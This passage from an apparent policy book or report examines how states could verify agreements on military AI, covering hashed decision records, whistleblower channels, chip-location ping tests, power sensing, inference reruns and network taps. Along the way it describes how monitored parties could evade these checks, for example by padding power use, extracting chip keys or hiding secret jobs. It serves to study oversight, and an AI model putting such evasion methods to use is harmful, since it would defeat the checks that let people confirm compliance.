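The 2014 paper relied on simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues used the same principle in an experiment to determine whether two metal objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. An inspector of military AI would also want a method like this, which establishes one fact and reveals almost nothing else.

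### When the weapon is software

Software is easier to check than a warhead in one respect. An inspector can compare cryptographic hashes to confirm that a file on a military server is the approved program, without using a neutron source or reading the code.

But a match covers only the file that the state chose to show. Destroying a warhead leaves a state with one fewer, and making another takes rare material and a large plant. Deleting a program in front of inspectors may not remove it from the state's possession, because the state could easily have kept a copy on a pocket-sized drive.

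The purpose of software is also harder to determine. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so finding it in an unexpected place is alarming. A language model that summarizes supply manuals can also summarize intercepted calls, using the same weights on the same machine. An inspector who finds the model can establish that the organization has access to it, and perhaps that it uses it in some way, but not whether it uses it for targeting.

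Software can also change as soon as inspectors leave. A drone that requires an operator's consent before firing might need only a short update to remove that requirement. Converting a civilian nuclear plant to make weapons material takes time and leaves traces, so regular visits are frequent enough to catch the change while it is under way, but no practical schedule of visits could catch a software update that takes a minute.

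*AI Verification* (2021), a report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed four methods for checking whether machines such as military drones contain AI and which functions the AI could control.

One approach is to inspect only *verification zones*, the parts of a system that AI must not control. If a treaty banned AI from deciding to fire, inspectors would examine the software that releases a drone's weapons and check that no AI could command it. They would not need to see the navigation or camera software, so the state would reveal less about the drone.

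Inspectors could also look for AI chips in the machine and trace which parts they are connected to. This is harder to fake than a software listing, because adding a connection later means opening the machine. However, a small model can run on an ordinary processor, so finding no AI chip would be only moderate evidence that the machine does not run AI.

The other two methods guard against changes to the code after the visit. In one, inspectors could keep hashes of the approved code and compare them with hashes of the code on the machine at the next visit, and the state could use anti-tamper techniques to make the code hard to alter. In the other, a monitor fixed to the machine could measure the faint radio signals that electronics give off as they run. These are called Van Eck radiation, after a Dutch researcher who showed in 1985 that they could reveal what was on a computer screen. An unusual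 pattern might mean that someone had changed the software.

CSET acknowledges that more research is needed to judge whether these mechanisms would work in practice. Legitimate updates are a problem because they change both the hash and the emissions, and armies at war may update drones every few days. A commander also may not want a rival's monitor, however narrow its purpose, attached to a working weapon.

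Verification zones are also a poor fit for Maven, the system for which there is the best evidence of a role in the Minab strike. Maven recommended targets to people, and nobody has reported that it could fire a missile. An inspector could have correctly found no AI in the missile's firing controls without learning how much the officers relied on Maven's advice.

### Borrowing from the nuclear inspectorate

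Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She judged how hard each would be technically, whether it needed an international body, who would want it and how soon it could exist. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
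|---|---|---|
| A database of news, journal articles, company announcements and other public material | A public database of model releases, leaks, research and hardware shipments | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state's agreements require | Companies publishing incidents, test results and outside audits | Medium: it depends on companies' willingness |
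| Itemized lists of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential lists of the hardware in a data centre | Low: it needs a central body with power to demand the lists |

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. Here, the tools that are easier to introduce would reveal less. A public database would collect admissions such as Schuyler Moore's and reporting such as Bloomberg's, which would help analysts notice contradictions, but it could contain only information that was already public. Inspectors would learn something new from the hardware lists, but those are the furthest from being introduced.

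Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including public sources and what other states volunteer. She recommends the same comparison for AI. Only the third stream now exists for a military targeting program.

The nuclear inventory lists also work because nuclear material, unlike software, cannot be copied. Inspectors take the amount at a plant at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there at the end. If eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, either the measurements are wrong or material has been lost or diverted. The same method works for chips, because a chip that moves to another building is no longer in the first. It does not work for models, because sending a copy to a second site leaves the first site's inventory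 unchanged.

### Which agreements states could verify

The most detailed assessment so far is broadly optimistic. In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined five kinds of agreement between states and estimated how well each could be verified immediately and after five years of serious effort. They split regulation into two cases:

| Agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
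|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge, such as findings on AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share resources, such as AI chips | Yes, on the same condition | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

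The conclusions are meant to hold under four pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers can spread the training of large models over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The second is that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to regulate even the most sensitive of these uses in detail.

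The two assumptions about secrecy matter most for military decisions, because they rule out any scheme in which inspectors read the logs. Harack and colleagues suggest installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and building a separate data centre whose hardware and code both sides have checked. This separate centre could test sensitive records and report only whether they complied with the rules. As in the warhead method, the inspector would get an answer without seeing the secret information. How the hardware would check a data centre's workload falls under the monitoring of computing power.

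Experts disagree widely about whether states could build such hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, reports estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that such hardware is impossible to build. The brief also warns that the protections in today's chips, which let two parties run agreed code on private data, would probably not withstand every state's attempts to break them.

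Agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small group of specialists contributed to several of them. Harack and Robert Trager took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief, as did Mauricio Baker, lead author on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Miles Brundage, who worked on both long reports. Nobody has yet tested a full verification system against a state that was trying to cheat.

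A rule that people must control military AI falls under two rows of the table. Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited for drones that pick their own targets, because the drones move, their technology is secret and no army wants a rival examining them. A program like Maven runs on servers, so a check of data-centre computation might one day show that it ran and what it recommended. Verification hardware in the data centre could not detect whether an officer then thought about the recommendation, because that is not a computation.

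### Sealed records of human decisions

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for a state to prove after an attack that a person had been in control. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, their paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, suggests that states keep evidence of each decision to attack and give a treaty body only a hash of it. If another party later challenged a state, that state would open selected records.

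Suppose an officer considers a program's recommendation to bomb a warehouse. The system stores a decision record containing the recommendation, the images and data on the officer's screen, the officer's identity, each command and the times. It adds a long random number to the record, computes a hash of the result, and sends the hash to the treaty body, which stamps it with the time of arrival. The record stays on the army's network. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the record's contents and testing the guess against the hash.

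A year later another state alleges that a machine chose the warehouse and nobody checked. The treaty body asks for the record, and inspectors read it under managed access, perhaps with the sensor's resolution blurred and the officer's name hidden. The hash has to come from the full version, so the state could compute it in front of the inspectors on a machine that both sides trust. If it matches the hash in the archive, the army did not write or alter the record after the complaint.

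Such a record would contain much of the information about Minab that outsiders still lack. It would also reveal far less than open inspection does, because thousands of records would stay sealed for each one that inspectors read.

Even the hashes reveal a little about the army's operations. If their number rose suddenly from 20 a day to 900, a rival would know that an offensive was starting. The army could hide the number by combining each day's hashes into one. But inspectors could not draw a random sample until the army disclosed how many records there were, so it would eventually have to reveal the pace of its operations, though perhaps only after the campaign.

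Inspectors do not need to open most of the records to find a common failure. Suppose an army lodges 1,000 records and no person properly reviewed 20 of the decisions. Each record that inspectors pick at random has a 98% chance of being a good one. If they check 100:

chance of finding at least one bad record = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

(The figure is about 88% if they never pick the same record twice.) A clean sample of 100 records would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.13 for the claim that 20 were bad, which is useful evidence of compliance. Checking 150 records would raise the chance of catching the army to 95%. Rare failures are much harder to find. If only two of the 1,000 decisions lacked review, a sample of 100 would miss both about 80% of the time.

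The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognize a bad record. An officer who approved a target after 20 seconds may have been careless, or may have studied the same site for an hour the day before. If inspectors identify only half of the bad records they open, their chance of finding at least one falls from 87% to 63%. A treaty would therefore have to define review by what a record can show, such as a minimum time or a second source the officer must open. Officers could still meet that definition without thinking, but they would at least have had the time and information to refuse.

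All of this depends on the army keeping complete and honest records. Suppose it never made records for 15 of the 20 bad decisions. Inspectors would then draw from 985 records, only five of which covered bad decisions, and their chance of finding any would fall to about 40%. If the army left out all 20, the chance would be zero, however many records they opened. As with Calder's signed records, serial numbers would not reveal decisions that were never recorded.

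Proving that an army's records are complete is the same problem as proving that Calder never ran a program, with a state in place of the insurer. Air strikes allow a partial solution, though, because bombs leave evidence that the army does not control. Inspectors could use satellite images, news reports and wreckage to list 50 strikes, then ask for the record of each, with a hash that arrived before the bomb fell. An army that had left a tenth of its strikes unrecorded would have less than a 1% chance of passing this check.

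This would work for the Minab school case, where the location and date are publicly known, but not for decisions that leave no public trace, such as putting a person under surveillance or adding a name to a list that nobody acts on. It also cannot show that a record is genuine, because a script could enter approvals under an officer's name, much as DOGE staff sent letters under the name of an NEH chairman who had not signed them. Detecting that would probably require someone who worked inside the organization.

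### Relying on insiders

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, argued that disarmament treaties should give citizens a legal right and duty to report violations. He called this societal verification. Recent proposals for AI treaties revive the idea, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to verify claims about advanced AI.

Wasil and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and payment for information that proves correct. They cite as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case about its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had reported it together received $83 million.

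A bank cannot lawfully stop its staff from calling a regulator, but a state can do much more to silence people. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that his institute had secretly developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while Russia was negotiating the treaty to ban chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. His disclosure was accurate, but it made little difference to inspectors for more than two decades. The treaty's members did not add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, after someone had used one in an attempted murder in England.

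Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state might physically or digitally prevent staff from contacting inspectors. They therefore propose that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. This would also help conceal sources, because an analyst who reveals something is harder to identify if inspectors talk to 40 analysts every spring than if that analyst alone travels to meet them.

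*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programmes and interviews among its six layers of verification. It notes that they need little new technology and could be ready before the hardware. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knew had a 1% chance of talking (an invented figure), a violation involving 100 people would be exposed 63% of the time, but one involving ten people only 10% of the time. A state that expects interviews can keep the group small. Bypassing review on a targeting program could take fewer people than building a secret missile, since many of the officers who use the program might not know that the review had been bypassed.

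Interviews under pressure can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Many of the scientists refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. The scientists did fear their government, but they would have feared it about as much whether or not Iraq had weapons, so their fear was poor evidence either way. A state that intimidates its staff also can't rely on interviews with them to prove its innocence.

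A treaty on military AI would have to change national law before anyone could safely speak to inspectors. An American or Chinese officer who told a foreign inspector about a classified targeting system today would be committing a serious crime. Governments might accept a narrow exception that let officers answer a fixed set of questions, such as whether they had ever approved a target without seeing the images, but not disclose how the system worked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly describes whistleblowing that is limited in scope and not public.

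### The American and Chinese statements of November 2026

The United States and China have recently said they agree on the principle such a treaty would protect. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

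China's official account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. It did not mention military decisions, and it presented the statement as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two men. The title of Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) shows that China was already using the phrase in September, so its use in November is little evidence of a new military commitment.

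Bessent's account of the conversation may well be accurate, but he was listing the achievements of the president's trip and could have presented a general remark by Xi as a military agreement. Neither government had published a text by early December. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in its headline that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

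The two governments put more in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also announced the dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua adds that the two militaries intend to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

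| Commitment | Where it appears | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part in major military decisions | Bessent's interview | Almost nothing without spies or leaks |
| AI remains under human control | China's written account of what Xi said | Nothing, because it names no system or action |
| An AI dialogue | China's written list and a White House announcement | Whether the meetings take place |
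| A channel for AI incidents | China's written list | Whether anyone answers, but not whether the answer is true |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | China's written list, as an intention | Whether both sides sign it |

Either side can check whether the other keeps its promises to talk, but the commitment that would restrain an army is the hardest to check. Its wording would be a problem even if inspectors were allowed in. Bessent said at one point that people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and at another only that no "major" operation should begin without a person. A general who launches an operation in which a thousand drones choose their own targets would meet the second standard but arguably break the first.

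The word "involved" also makes Bessent's rule weak. An officer probably approved the strike on the school in Minab, which would have satisfied the rule, even though there is little evidence that anyone checked carefully.

Satellite images can't show the United States or China whether the other's officer read the images or just pressed a key. Intercepted messages or a human source might reveal it, but a government that acted publicly on such evidence could lose the source. China would probably learn more than the United States from open sources, because American reporters, courts and members of Congress have revealed a good deal about Maven and Claude, and China has no comparable free press or independent courts. This gives the United States a reason to want formal inspection and China a reason to avoid it.

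The prospects for formal inspection are poor for now. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A treaty body that holds hashes and sends inspectors would be a form of global regulation. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear arsenal comparable to those the United States and Russia allowed.

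The incident channel could still be useful before a treaty exists. If an American strike killed Chinese citizens, Beijing could ask whether AI had recommended the target and who had approved it. The United States might be unable to answer even if it wanted to, just as its military could not answer when Airwars asked about the 2024 strike in Iraq. Either government could fix that on its own by keeping decision records, and could make its answers more credible by depositing the records' hashes with a neutral state.

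## Monitoring computing power

Most proposals for verifying compliance with rules on the most advanced AI start with chips, because inspectors can keep an inventory of chips but not of models. Inspectors would locate the chips, measure how heavily they are used and check a sample of the computations they ran.

### Why chips are the preferred target

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from these suppliers onward instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A state that hides a data centre, or a developer that splits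 a training run among many sites, still needs chips.

Accounting for chips is also less intrusive than accounting for electricity, data or algorithms. Electricity has so many other uses that inspectors would have to examine a whole economy to account for it. Data and algorithms fit on a small drive, so they are easy to hide.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the owners of large clusters declare their chips and how they used them. Inspectors would confirm that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre went undeclared. The system would be about as strong as the weakest of these checks, because a cheater would need to get past only one.

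### Finding the data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite because it needs rows of cooling equipment and usually its own electrical substation. The research group Epoch AI publishes capacity estimates for some of the largest sites, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. An analyst can estimate a rough limit on how much power a building can use by counting the cooling units and multiplying by the heat each one removes. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them.

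An estimate based on a site's cooling units shows how much computing the site could support, not what hardware it contains. Some of the units may be spares, newer chips do more work with the same power, and ordinary web servers need cooling too. An electricity bill would show how much power the site uses, but an outsider can see it only if the utility or the owner cooperates.

Smaller sites are much harder to spot. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about seven megawatts, which is normal for a factory. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of roughly this size could train a large model together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks, partly because a state could build underground or underwater. Hiding a site this way would create other risks for the state, since few companies know how to build an underwater data centre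 and any of their employees might reveal the project.

Sales records are another way to monitor computing power, but they often don't show where a chip goes after the first buyer. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each step. One estimate is that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls, which would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

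A US Commerce Department rule from November 2026 restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Licences give investigators a declared destination for each shipment, but someone still has to check that the chips are there.

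### Checking where the chips are

The simplest check is a visit in which inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if states allowed it.

A *ping test* checks a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Smugglers can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but they cannot make it look closer than it is.

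The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracts it could load it onto a computer in an approved country and have that computer respond in place of a chip located elsewhere. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 overview of work by its employees Scher and Thiergart, says that current chips are not designed to keep a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

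Tavenner reported that researchers at CSET compared ways of locating a chip, including ping tests, visits, mailed-in chips, video inspections and inventory software. Only visits and ping tests met their standards for security and accuracy. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping tests did. They still recommend visits as a follow-up, which makes sense because a failed ping shows only that something is wrong.

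No US law requires these checks yet. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to explore them, and Senator Tom Cotton (2025) reminded the department of this in a letter about smuggling through Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reported in mid-November that lawmakers were negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill.

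The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, with "periodic" audits as one option. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. The bill's wording would allow surprise visits but does not require them.

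The chip industry's main American trade group called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of that group, had told him privately that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not confirm the conversation. CSET's conclusion is better evidence that ping tests are practical.

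Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. The bill also covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not reveal where American agencies keep theirs.

### Measuring activity and spotting training

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to determine how the chips' time is used. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner's declared work accounts for 7 million of them, inspectors would want to know what happened in the other 200,000. Power sensors could show whether the chips were idle.

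Power use also gives clues about the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in step. During inference, when chips answer users' questions, their power use follows demand. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Claude used records of chips' power, memory, speed and temperature to classify the work as training or inference and estimate the size of the model being trained or run.

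An owner who expects this test can disguise the pattern, for instance by running useless calculations to keep power use steady. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to classify the work of a state that was trying to cheat, but easier if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each kind of work looks like on those chips.

Inspectors could instead make large-scale training impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group that writes 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, sends out only 0.4 megabytes a second. Chips that train a model together must share updates to its weights, and one full update for a model with 200 billion weights is about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending that update at 0.4 megabytes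 a second would take more than 11 days.

This limit would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. But developers are learning to compress updates and send them less often. A thousandfold reduction in the data sent would cut the 11 days to about 17 minutes.

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and learn from the successful attempts. Much of the computing in this process goes into generating these attempts, so a cluster doing it could look like one serving customers.

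### Rerunning a sample of the work

Sensors can suggest that a cluster was running a model but not confirm which one. To check this, an inspector could rerun a random sample of the declared work on a trusted computer and compare the results. However, even an honest owner's results may not match exactly, because computers can round numbers differently.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing at once.

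Rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token a model picks next when its two best candidates are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and gave 80 different answers. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that different types of chip can also produce different answers from the same model, input and random seed. A dishonest owner could therefore blame a real change on rounding.

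One solution is to make the chips add numbers in the same order every time. An early version slowed models by about 20%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted the approach. *LLM-42* proposes a variant with less overhead for the requests that need it, such as those an auditor might examine. The system writes text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any part that does not match.

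Karvonen and colleagues instead allow for small differences. The owner and the inspector use the same random seed, which removes most legitimate reasons for their answers to differ. The inspector gives the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model and checks, for each token, whether the copy would have chosen the same one. More than 98% of tokens matched when the owner was honest. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly identify a model compressed to four bits per weight. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and some were hard to detect at all when the inspector had to allow for several types of chip. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, far fewer than leading models.

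*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that there is usually no need to allow for differences between the original run and a rerun if the owner records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests were processed together. With all of these fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except with a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

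Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, so an inspector would not need to use or trust the same hardware. The program has reproduced a complete run of a model with four billion weights. It does not yet handle training, chips from other makers, or the design used by most leading models, in which only part of the model processes each token.

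Exact matching can also expose undeclared work. If an owner adds a secret request to a batch of declared ones, the chips process a larger batch, which often changes the rounding of the declared answers. But in Cankaya's tests this effect disappeared when models processed inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, so a secret job could go unnoticed alongside long documents.

Inspectors would need to rerun only a small random sample of requests. A sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one in every thousand, however many requests there are in total. Cankaya estimates that a few dozen ordinary processors could rerun that many in a day. Inspectors would still need sensors and an inventory of chips to detect unrecorded use, which the sample would miss.

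### Combining the checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* arranges these methods, together with the whistleblower programmes and interviews familiar from arms control, in six layers. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | What it could reveal | What exists | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | Early versions in current chips | Much better protection from the chips' owners, and perhaps new chips |
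| Taps on network cables | Data that does not fit the declared work | Taps for ordinary networks | Devices for the fastest links, and software to interpret the data |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns | More activity than the declared work explains | Basic sensors and early rerun methods | Accurate predictions of power use, and secure computers for reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know and choose to report | Models from other industries | Legal protection and regular contact with inspectors |
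| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Models from other industries and treaties | Agreement on what inspectors may ask |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and false declarations | Existing spy agencies | A way to convince states that cannot see the evidence |

Security features inside chips would give the most detailed evidence, but they are also the hardest to trust because the organization being monitored owns the chips. These features rely on remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of what it is running. Intel counted 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such protections. If a flaw is built into the hardware, the only remedy may be to replace the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so both sides can examine them and add them to existing machines.

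The layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a state finds a flaw that lets its chips sign false records. Power sensors might still detect that the chips did more work than was recorded, and any of the engineers who found the flaw could report it. Such reports may become less likely as AI takes over more of the engineers' work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and a project run mostly by AI agents would have far fewer people who might report a violation.

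Some failures would affect several layers at once. Taps and power sensors work only in data centres that inspectors know about, so neither would work at a secret site. Inspectors would then depend on informants, spies and the inventory of chips. Treating the six layers as independent would therefore overstate the protection they provide, at least against secret sites.

Most methods for monitoring computing power are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they examined would need years of research. Visits were the main exception. They were hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, records snapshots of its memory and can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years before fitting it to existing chips. In March 2026 MIRI still described secure chips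 as a subject for research.

### A design for chips already in use

Cankaya's working paper proposes a scheme meant to work without waiting for new chips. The scheme assumes that each side expects the other to cheat if it can do so secretly, and that neither will trust a complex chip the other has made. The inspected state would keep its own machines and allow simple devices on the cables that connect groups of a few hundred chips to the outside.

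A tap copies all the data that passes through a cable and computes hashes of it. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors, and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room inside the data centre. At least three computers there, from different suppliers, check the data against the hashes, rerun the work and test whether it complied with the rules. If the computers agree, they release a short verdict. An owner who has lost or changed the data fails the check.

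Each side watches what the other's equipment sends out. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything that leaves the inspectors' tap, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets. Splitters contain no electronics and are easy to examine under a microscope.

Many of the parts are already on sale. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But nobody has shown that the whole system works against a hostile state. Cankaya lists unsolved problems, such as blocking secret signals sent by radio or through power lines, and finding out whether the owner can explain all the traffic that leaves the chips. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

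Mathematical proofs might one day replace the sealed room. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an owner prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is too slow for routine use but could be practical for small samples.

Cankaya, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for MIRI, which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent it. MIRI therefore has a reason to hope verification is possible. But the working paper acknowledges its gaps and invites experts to find more.

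### How little computing a decision needs

These systems can miss the kind of AI use that matters most to Calder's patient or to a family in Minab. Suppose an organization has a language model review 1,000 cases a day, reading and writing 100,000 tokens for each. That is 100 million tokens a day. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight it actively uses. For a model with 200 billion active weights:

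2 × 200 billion × 100 million = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, would need about 28 hours to do these calculations. Two chips could therefore do them each day. The model would not fit in the memory of two H100s, so the organization would probably use a server with eight or more. Chips also run less efficiently when generating text than when processing input. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, a dozen chips would be enough. Two eight-chip servers would use about as much power as a public charger for an electric car.

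A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million times as much computation as a day of these reviews. It would occupy 30,000 such chips for about three months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. At the bottom of that range, 5,000 chips running for 90 days provide 10.8 million chip-hours. Reviewing 1,000 cases a day for a year would take about 10,000 chip-hours, less than a thousandth as much. Sensors with a 1% error on a cluster of 10,000 chips could miss 72,000 chip-hours a month, enough for more than 80 organizations to run such reviews undetected.

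Simpler systems probably need even less computing power. nH Predict and Lavender, for example, produced estimates and scores rather than long texts. Monitoring designed to catch large training runs would not detect them.

The report suggests that chip security features and network taps might show that the weights of a leading model never left a group of monitored chips. Inspectors could then be confident that every use of that model, however small, was on record. But this would work only for models whose developers had kept the weights secret from the start.

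### Searching the logs for forbidden uses

If an organization does run its model in a monitored data centre, inspectors could search the records for forbidden uses. Cankaya designed the tap system with such searches in mind and considers the use of an approved model for forbidden work the hardest violation to catch. An AI inspector in the sealed room would read the sampled requests and report only whether they broke the rules. Anthropic already uses a related method, Clio, which analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only high-level summaries.

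The big advantage of such a search over live monitoring is that inspectors could search old records again with better software, so anyone cheating would have to evade detection methods that do not exist yet.

But random sampling would be a slow way to find rare uses. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, handled about two trillion tokens a day in late 2025. At an average of roughly 6,000 tokens per request, that is about 330 million requests a day. If 1,000 of them were forbidden case reviews, a daily sample of 10,000 requests would have a 3% chance of including one. Over a year, the samples would contain about 11 forbidden reviews. If the AI inspector wrongly flagged one innocent request in a thousand, it would also raise about 3,650 false alarms in that year.

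A search is much more effective when inspectors know what to look for. After a strike like the one in Minab, they could use the sealed room to search a particular week's records for the site's coordinates. A regulator could do the same with the patient's name and the date of Calder's refusal. A match would be strong evidence that AI was used, but not that it influenced the decision or that there was human review.

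Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a military secret. If a rival could ask whether a certain building appeared in an army's records, it could learn which of its own bases the army had found. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of a few bits from the sealed room could matter. Governments would therefore probably insist on approving each question or exempt military data centres altogether, and either would limit what inspectors could learn about targeting.

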